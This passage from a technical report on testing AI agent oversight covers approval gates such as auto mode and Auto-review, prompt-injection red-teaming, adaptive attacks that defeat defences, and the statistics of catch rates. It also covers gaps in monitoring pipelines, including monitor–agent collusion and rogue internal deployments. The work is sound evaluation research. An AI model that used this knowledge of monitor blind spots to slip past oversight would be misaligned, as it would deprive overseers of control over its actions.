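Reweighting assumes that the rate of harmful actions doesn't depend on the gate. An attacker breaks this assumption by looking for cases the gate gets wrong and using them. Suppose a gate always misses one kind of harmful action, which happens by accident once per 100,000 actions. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary actions has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, and a single example would hardly change the gate's score. But the gate would miss 100% of the harmful actions from an attacker who exploits this gap.

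An adversarial test measures the success rate per attack, as the Trajectory Labs results do. This doesn't measure everyday risk either, because most real tasks contain no attack. Test attacks are also often more skilful than most real ones. But attacks may not stay rare, because people have more reason to attack a system once attacks on it work.

### Fixed, held-out and adaptive tests

| Test | Where the attacks come from | What a low attack success rate supports |
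|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A set list, the same for every system and often public | The system resists these particular attacks |
| Held-out | Attacks that the defence's developers have never seen | The defence also works on new attacks of similar kind and difficulty |
| Adaptive | Attacks that someone improves in response to the defence | An attacker with that skill, budget and access rarely succeeds |

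A test can belong to more than one type. For example, the Trajectory Labs scenarios were held out from Anthropic, and they were also fixed because nobody optimised them against either gate.

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for detecting when a new version has become worse. A high attack success rate shows that a weakness exists, but a low one is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to suit each defence, identifies two ways for a defence to get a low rate without being robust. The first is that the agent's model may already resist the attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested with that model scored close to zero. The second is that the defence may block so much that the agent gets less work done, which often happened when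 defences suppressed the fixed attacks. Attacks adapted to the defences regained a meaningful success rate against most of those that had looked strong.

*MetaPI* (2026) found a similar result with attacks built from 50 tasks in each of three existing agent benchmarks. No defence kept both security and usefulness high under adaptive attack, although the same defences had done well on earlier benchmarks. The main comparison used a single agent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the result may not hold for agents that are harder to attack.

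A held-out test rules out the possibility that attacks rarely succeed because the developers tuned the defence to the test. It can do this only once, because after the developers have studied the failures and fixed them, the same attacks are no longer held out for the next version.

A low attack success rate in an adaptive test is the best evidence of the three, but an attacker who makes little effort will also produce one. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence, checked for this. It reported results for fixed and adaptive attacks separately, and allowed the adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 61 sampled cases. For one agent model, it then raised the limit to 500 and concluded that the low success rate was not simply due to too few attempts. The adaptive test used a setting with a stronger safety margin, so the result may not hold for a looser one.

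### A held-out retest of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot and tested it again after Anthropic had improved it. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the pilot inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, and also used existing monitoring benchmarks and live tests. Anthropic describes the sequence:

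1. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
2. Anthropic hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.
3. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

On the held-out set, the hardened gate caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is better evidence that the improvement generalises, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic could tune against.

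Reporting both changes is more informative than reporting the new miss rate alone. Applied to 100 attacks with a starting miss rate of 12%, they give:

| | Caught after hardening | Missed after hardening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Missed before | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The total of eight misses is close to the published 7%, given that "about half" and "about 2%" are rounded. The newly missed attacks cancel nearly a third of the gain. If the same two rates applied to a set of attacks of which the old gate missed less than about 4%, the hardening would have increased the number of misses.

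Some attacks might have had a different result even without the hardening, because a language model can judge the same action differently on two occasions. A tester can find out how many by running the old version twice. Anthropic also doesn't report how the hardening affected false holds, so part of the improvement could come from the gate stopping more actions of every kind.

A test set also needs to define what counts as a miss. Apollo asks whether a gate should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent is about to run or publish it. If a test scores the earlier step, a gate that waits for the later one will appear to miss attacks.

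The retest measures how often the gate catches deliberate attempts to get past it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything the company expects Claude to do unprompted.

### The US guidance of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) is an early official account of how to test agents against attackers. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The paper's results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and are now of historical interest, but the method is still a good template.

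CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public test framework with four simulated settings (office work, travel, Slack messages and banking). In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters planted instructions to do something harmful. CAISI fixed bugs in the framework and added more serious harms, such as running an untrusted program and sending out all of a user's cloud files.

CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this particular model. They used a random subset of the office tasks to develop the attacks and measured success on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. CAISI held tasks out from the attackers, which shows that an attack works beyond the tasks used to develop it. Apollo instead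 held attacks out from the defenders, which shows that a defence works beyond the attacks used to improve it.

CAISI also recommended reporting each kind of harm separately. Five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but they ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average weights these equally, so a defence could lower it considerably by stopping only the harmless emails.

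### From one attempt to many

CAISI then tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate, counting a task as a success if any attempt worked, rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the formula fits individual cases, including 159 harmful prompts that attackers tried repeatedly on several chatbots. The formula fails when a tester uses an average success rate for p. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results of CAISI's test and three tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The last two rows come from the automated attacker and 40 coding scenarios described earlier.

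| Test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Formula applied to the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Planted-instruction benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Coding scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 200 | Almost 100% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Coding scenarios, Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |

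The formula's prediction is too high every time because some cases are much harder to attack than others. *The Retry Tax* (2026), a paper about agents that retry failed tasks, gives an example with an average success rate of 50%. If every task has that rate, two attempts complete 75% of tasks. If half the tasks have a rate of 90% and the other half 10%, two attempts complete only 59%, because the second attempt goes mostly to the hard tasks, where it usually fails again.

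The correct calculation applies the formula to each case separately and then averages the results. For the unequal tasks, two attempts succeed 99% of the time on the easy half and 19% on the hard half, which averages 59%. This method requires several attempts at every case, and very low success rates are still difficult to estimate. If an attack fails 200 times out of 200, its true success rate could be zero or one in 1,000, and at the higher rate an attacker with 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by fitting a distribution to the success rates of all the cases, including those too low to measure individually.

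An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, even on a single case. Oversight can also end a series of attempts early. Auto mode returns to human approval after three blocks in a row, so a blocked attacker may not get a fourth attempt without a person seeing it. A test that resets the system after each attempt leaves out this protection.

Total harm is simpler to calculate. The expected number of successes in k attempts is k times the average success rate, even if the attempts are not independent, provided the attacks continue after the first success. Anthropic points out in its system card for Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would compromise one agent on average. The company that makes the agent faces all thousand attempts, even if each inbox belongs to a different company that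 faces only one.

### Effort, knowledge and the attacks on the baseline

The same system card reports results for two versions of the automated attacker on the 40 coding scenarios. The security firm Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The probes are the ones that scan tool results for planted instructions.

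| Agent's model | Attacker | Without probes | With probes | Relative reduction per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Earlier | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Earlier | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 | 19% |

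For Opus 5, the probes reduce the success rate per attempt by 2.3 percentage points against the weaker attacker and by 72.7 points against the stronger one, about 30 times as much. These figures include requests that a classifier rerouted to an older model. But an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeds in every scenario, so the probes add nothing by that measure. For Sonnet 5, most of the relative reduction disappears. A published reduction therefore applies to the attacker and number of attempts tested, and it can shrink or grow when either changes.

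Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model. The attacker trained on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. The results are useful as a stress test, but 18.21% is not a forecast of how often attacks on Opus 5 with probes will succeed in real use.

A tester should also report who or what produced the attacks. In *MetaPI*, success rates varied with the model that wrote the attacks, and three of the attacking models reached at least 50%. Human effort also matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so one successful attack was not enough to distinguish between them, but the number of successes differed sharply.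 Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak systems will therefore tend to make a strong system look safer than it is.

Evaluators should also state whether the attacker knew that the defence existed, had read its rules and could see its decisions. The same applies when the agent itself is the adversary, as in control evaluations, where a model stands in for a misbehaving agent and testers measure how often the oversight misses the harm the model attempts. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how the test cases were made.

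To measure added benefit, the tester must also attack the baseline, using comparable attacks. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks, planted content and limit on what the attacker can change. It also runs each task without the attack, which reveals defences that score well by refusing everything. Attacks from public competitions can make the comparison unfair, because those tailored to one model tend to work better on that model than on others. For this reason, Anthropic stopped reporting benchmark results for models that the participants had targeted.

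Using identical attacks in an adaptive test can be unfair, because an attack designed to get past a gate may work poorly on an agent without one. A low success rate on the unguarded agent would make the gate's benefit look too small. *AutoDojo*'s adapted attacks did worse than the fixed ones in a few cases, mostly against defences that were already weak. The tester should therefore give the attacker the same budget against each system separately and compare the best attacks found against each. If the baseline faces attacks optimised against it while the guarded agent faces only old ones, the gate's benefit will look too large because the attacker put less effort into the guarded agent.

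## How certain a measured difference is

The uncertainty in a catch rate depends mainly on how many harmful actions the test contained. Real ones are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample would need about 520,000 actions to contain 52 harmful ones.

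### Intervals for small counts

The reported miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 8% to 30%. If the true rate were at the lower end, nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For the false-hold rate of 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

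A common shortcut calculates the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. This gives 7% to 28% for the 52 actions, which is roughly right, but for a test with no misses it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

The miss rate's wide interval, 8% to 30%, has little effect on the full gate's false holds per catch. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the earlier estimate of 48 becomes a range of 43 to 57. The choice between the full gate and the fast check alone is much less certain, because it depends on the roughly five misses that the second stage added. Five in 52 has an interval of about 3% to 21%, so using the fast check alone could produce anywhere from 3,900 to 25,000 extra false holds per extra catch, compared with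 the earlier estimate of 7,800.

The fast check's reported miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, though the article doesn't explain it. If so, the 17% could also be an average, but the interval would hardly narrow, because rerunning the classifier adds no new actions.

### Repeated runs of one scenario

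None of the 720 attacks succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs test. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.4%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who report no complications in n cases approximate the upper 95% limit on the complication rate as 3 ÷ n.

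However, the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. An attack that fails once against a model will probably fail again. If all ten runs of each scenario had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. N runs of one scenario are worth

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8, and the limit for the 72 scenarios is about 2.3%. Correlations this high do occur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The Trajectory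 Labs result for auto mode cannot reveal its own ρ, because every attempt had the same outcome.

Clustering also widens the interval for the attack success rate against Codex's Auto-review, where 42 of 720 attacks succeeded. The interval is about 4% to 8% if the attempts were independent, and about 2% to 14% if the attempts within each scenario either all succeeded or all failed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

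variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + average variance within a scenario ÷ K) ÷ n

where n is the number of scenarios and K the number of runs of each. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second run then cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. By the same formula, 720 scenarios run once each would have a quarter of the variance of 72 scenarios run ten times. Testers who want a precise average should therefore spend most of their budget on new scenarios, although they still need repeats to estimate how often an attack works on a particular one.

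When results vary between scenarios, a tester can calculate an interval by resampling whole scenarios. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, did this in a study of trust boundaries in multi-agent systems. Agents could request protected actions, such as paying an expense, and a gate checked whether the proof of authorisation was valid. The part of the study that tested this gate had 48 tasks and 2,688 calls to four models. The procedure was as follows:

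1. Draw tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Keep all the results that belong to each drawn task and recalculate the difference between conditions.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

When the proofs were invalid, the model Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, and the gate let none of these requests through. The interval for this 52.1-point difference was 39.2 to 64.6 points, about as wide as it would be with 60 independent trials. Repeated calls on the same tasks therefore added little precision.

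Resampling can't measure uncertainty when all the results are the same. The gate blocked every invalid proof, so every resampled set also gave a rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues warn that such zero-width intervals do not mean certainty about unseen tasks. The 3 ÷ n limit, where n is the number of tasks, is more informative here.

Even a correct limit may be too high to be useful. If attacks succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, 720 independent attempts would still produce no successes 49% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, below a certain harm rate, no test of feasible size can make a result of zero harm informative. Some published results of zero also omit the numbers needed to calculate a limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited developers' zero and near-zero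 results and notes that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding rule might not mean zero events.

### Testing both conditions on the same cases

Auto mode alone stopped 800 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, and the tester alone stopped six. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 806 disagreements. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The test statistic is

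(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (800 − 6)² ÷ 806 ≈ 782

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance cannot explain this result. The 95% interval for the difference in catch rates is about 73 to 78 percentage points. This treats the commands as independent, and the published results don't give the number of distinct commands. If the vendor used only a few, the figures would say much less about how auto mode handles others.

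When there are few disagreements, the p-value can depend heavily on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The usual test gives p = 0.034 and the exact test gives p = 0.070. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives p = 0.039.

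Anthropic's article gives only percentages for Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, but judging whether the improvement could be chance also requires the counts. Per 100 attacks, the hardened gate caught about six that the earlier version had missed, and missed about two that the earlier version had caught. If the set had 100 attacks, the mid-p value would be 0.18, and the improvement could easily be chance. With 1,000 attacks and the same percentages, the mid-p value would be well below 0.001.

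### How many tasks a comparison needs

Consider a gate that is supposed to cut the share of tasks ending in harm from 2% to 1%. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

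where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates and r is the correlation between the outcomes with and without the gate on the same task. If r is zero, V is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, and N is 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,320.

| Design | r | Tasks in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 0 | 2,320 |
| Same tasks, moderate correlation | 0.5 | 1,220 |
| Same tasks, and the gate only ever removes harm | 0.70 | 780 |

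Pairing helps because some tasks are more dangerous than others with or without a gate, and comparing each task with itself removes that variation. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The last row of the table shows the best case, and replaying a run from just before the harmful action can come close to it. Even then, the result depends on about eight tasks whose outcomes differ with and without the gate.

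All these figures assume one run per task. With ten runs per task and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, an unpaired comparison would need 5.5 times as many runs. A test with only 300 different tasks in each condition would detect the fall from 2% to 1% about one time in six, so a non-significant result would not show that the gate was useless.

The direct comparison becomes impractical at realistic base rates, because detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% takes about 235,000 tasks in each condition. Multiplying a separately measured catch rate by an estimated base rate avoids this problem, but the uncertainty in both rates carries over to the result.

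### Errors in the labels

These calculations also assume that every label is right. When a model judges whether a run was harmful, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true harm rate, s is the judge's sensitivity (its catch rate) and t is its specificity (one minus its false-alarm rate). For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and a gate might cut harm from 2% to 1%.

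| | True harm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 2.00% | 3.76% |
| With the gate | 1.00% | 2.88% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 23% |

Most of the runs labelled harmful are false alarms, which the gate cannot reduce. The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

p = (measured rate + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

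This is the same formula used to estimate a base rate from an auditor's flags. It turns 3.76% back into (0.0376 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88 = 2%, and 2.88% back into 1%.

Uncertainty in the estimates of s and t makes the corrected rate uncertain too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 5.3% of pregnant women in a survey tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 points, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. The same problem arises when harm is rare. If the judge raised ten false alarms in 500 harmless runs, the 95% interval for its specificity would be about 96.4% to 99.0%. The corrected rate with the gate could then range from below zero, which is impossible, to 2.2%.

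A judge may also make different errors in the two conditions. Records from the guarded agent contain blocked actions and explanations, which might make a harmless run look suspicious. If specificity were 97% for those runs and 98% for the others, the measured rate with the gate would be 3.87%, and the gate would appear to increase harm. Applying the same correction to both conditions would not fix this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a shared correction made the better of two models look worse in real data. Testers should have people label a random sample from each condition and estimate the judge's error rates separately.

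A judge's report of no harm is weak evidence if the judge misses most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of deployed transaction agents that found only about a fifth of the problem patterns and reported a rate of 0% on one batch. Without human labels, that 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. If the judge were known to catch 20% of problems, the 3 ÷ n limit would be five times as high.

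### Review verdicts and model versions

Some layers can return "review", which sends an action to a person. In Yang's study of stacked layers, the GPT-5.5 judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 3 for the rule layer and 2 to 17 for the Claude judges. According to Yang, counting these verdicts as misses instead of catches reversed the conclusions from five results.

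| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with those of the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it catches after three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Significant wins for rules plus a judge over two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

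In the first row, GPT-5.5 goes from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. The changes in the last two rows fall short of a reversal. In every case, counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that deferred most. The right count depends on what the human reviewer does. If reviewers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous actions sent to them, as the people in Anthropic's tester study did, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 8.7%. A tester without data on the reviewers should report both counts.

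The model under test can also change during a study. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name in a field of the response. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful actions in the set about cloud services and 32% in the set used to tune the rules, so any difference in the judge's results between these sets partly reflects a difference between models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the majority version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so the main results use all 560.

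Version changes can have large effects. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later collection. The wording and delivery of the tasks matter too. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of 379 safe actions in one collection recorded as using Sonnet 4.6 and 76 in another. No confidence interval calculated from either collection alone would have included both results. Testers should fix the model version, record which model answered each call, and alternate between guarded and unguarded runs instead of completing one set first, so that such changes aren't mistaken for an effect of the oversight.

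## Published evaluations and evidence from live use

Companies that run agents have data that outside testers lack, such as real tasks, real permissions and records of what an agent did after a hold. Their publications could therefore provide better evidence about the factors behind a prevented harm than any benchmark, but so far they cover only some of those factors.

### Auto-review's published metrics

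Trębacz and colleagues published these figures for Codex's Auto-review in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | 99.1% |
| Catch rate, overeager actions | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Catch rate, prompt injection | Synthetic | 99.3% |
| Catch rate, MonitoringBench (hard set) | Whole runs, caught if the reviewer would reject any action | 96.1% |

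The approval rate is the closest measure here to a false-hold rate, but using it that way assumes that the user's decision was correct. Trębacz and colleagues themselves say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. In Anthropic's tester study, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

Suppose a share h of the actions that users approved was harmful. The share that the reviewer denies is then

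h × c + (1 − h) × f

where c is the catch rate and f the false-hold rate. The published figure implies that this share is 0.9%. If none of the approved actions was harmful, every denial was a false hold and f is 0.9%. If 0.5% were harmful and the reviewer caught 90.3% of those, half of its denials were correct and f is about 0.45%. If 1% were harmful, nearly all the denials were correct and f is close to zero. The approval rate therefore gives a rough upper limit on false holds. It is a poor target for improvement, because a reviewer would score higher by repeating the users' mistakes, and a gate that always allows would score 100%. The sample also leaves out requests that users rejected, some of which would have been real catches.

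The MonitoringBench figure isn't comparable with the other two catch rates, because long runs give the reviewer many chances to reject an action. A reviewer that rejected 0.9% of actions at random would reject at least one in 60% of runs with 100 actions. Interpreting the 96.1% requires knowing how often the reviewer rejects at least one action in harmless runs.

All three catch rates cover only the actions the reviewer sees, which are those that reach outside the sandbox. These made up 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot. A reviewer with a 90.3% catch rate would stop 6.5% of all harmful actions if they reach outside no more often than other actions, and 86% if 95% of them do. The published figures are consistent with both cases. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still delete unsaved work or switch off a test. OpenAI could narrow the range by auditing a random sample of the actions that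 stayed inside.

### From the first flag to human review

A monitor that reads an agent's work afterwards prevents nothing until somebody acts on its flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assessed what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about this kind of monitoring. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, records constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take.

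Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag records, but not how many of the flagged records pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either system. It asks companies to report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

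An invented example with 1,000 harmful runs shows why the later stages matter.

| Stage | Share that passes | Harmful runs left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the run | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags it | 95% | 855 |
| Later filters send it to a person | 60% | 513 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 80% | 410 |

A developer that published only the flag rate would report 95% for a system that escalates 41% of harmful runs.

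The filters probably discard many flags. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes in general terms how an AI lab monitors its coding agents, with only tens of cases a week reaching human reviewers. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 alerts in five months average about 46 a week. If its monitor had covered 10 million runs in that time and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them, there would have been 10,000 false flags. The later stages would then have had to drop at least 90% of all flags, which could easily have included some real cases.

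OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a longer pipeline: activation probes (classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. An audit is better evidence than employee reports if the auditors pick records at random. But with four automated layers before a person, it becomes more important to report the share of attacks that gets through the whole pipeline.

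*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July. They had access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff. Much of their work went into estimating coverage, the fraction of agent activity that the system monitors. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

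GovAI also asks that synthetic attacks resemble real ones, which may be the hardest request to meet. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study by Griffin and colleagues, calls this a difficult, unsolved problem. The miss rate measured in that study varied widely with the choice of attacks, so even a catch rate for the whole pipeline could be far from the rate in real use.

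### Claims for independent evaluators to test

Outsiders with enough access could measure some of these quantities themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and try to verify or falsify its safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this to monitors and propose six claims, including these three:

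- Coverage: the developer runs monitors in every setting where it deploys agents internally.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning roughly an agent operating inside the company outside its control.
- Trust: the developer can trust the monitors themselves.

The calculation of prevented harm includes a layer's coverage, the share of harmful actions it sees, and its capability, the share of those it catches. Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists collusion between a monitor and an agent of the same kind as a recognised risk. If they colluded, a catch rate measured on attacks from other sources would be higher than the monitor's actual catch rate on that agent.

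The coverage claim is easy to test because a single unmonitored setting refutes it. However, how much safety the oversight adds depends on how much harm happens in that setting, so evaluators would need to report the share of harm that occurs there as well as whether the claim holds. They would also need data on blocking and containment, which monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out. Their claims concern whether the company would notice and disclose an incident, not how much damage it would prevent.

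*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons developers may have to limit what outsiders see and publish: exposure of intellectual property, legal or reputational damage if evaluators find something improper, and staff time. These are stronger reasons to control access than to withhold a few rates. The share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer reveals little about how a monitor works, although a low figure could embarrass the company. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings.

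A trial of this approach began in November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and will have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. This right matters because readers can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing what the evaluators could check.

### Three designs for live use

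In a silent run, a gate assesses every action and records its decision but blocks nothing. People then label the actions it would have held and a random sample of the rest, which gives a catch rate, a false-hold rate and a base rate from the same real work. Because the actions go ahead, the company also sees how much harm they did. It should keep its existing checks on during the test so that it doesn't knowingly let an agent wipe a database. The results therefore show what the gate could add to those checks.

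When harmful actions are rare, a random sample of unflagged actions can easily contain none of the ones the gate missed. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the gate catches 83%, it misses 17 in a million actions, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged actions would contain 0.17 of them on average. Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from actions that a second monitor rates as risky, as long as they also sample the rest and weight each action to account for its chance of selection. Running the gate silently, without holding any actions, can't show what the agent would have done after a hold, or whether users would have given it riskier work if the gate had been active.

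The company can measure both by randomly assigning some users the gate and others the alternative, then comparing total harm per task. It should assign whole teams to the same group where colleagues share code and habits, and it should count users in their original group even if they switch modes. Dropping users who switched would bring back self-selection and hide one of the gate's effects, which is that some users turn it off.

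A company need not force anyone to use a mode, because it can randomise the default. Suppose half of new accounts start with the gate on, and that 80% of tasks in this half run with the gate, compared with 30% in the other half. If harm occurs in 0.15% of tasks in the first half and 0.20% in the second, the default lowers harm by 0.05 percentage points. The effect of the gate itself, on tasks whose mode depended on the default, is

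0.05 ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10 points

This holds if the default affects harm only by changing which mode people use. Anthropic made auto mode the default on some plans in August 2026 and kept it optional on others. If it had switched accounts to the new default in random order, the rollout would have been a randomized experiment. The plans have different customers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

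Comparing users who chose different modes is the cheapest option, since the records already exist. It is also the easiest to misread.

### Manual approval and auto mode in flagged sessions

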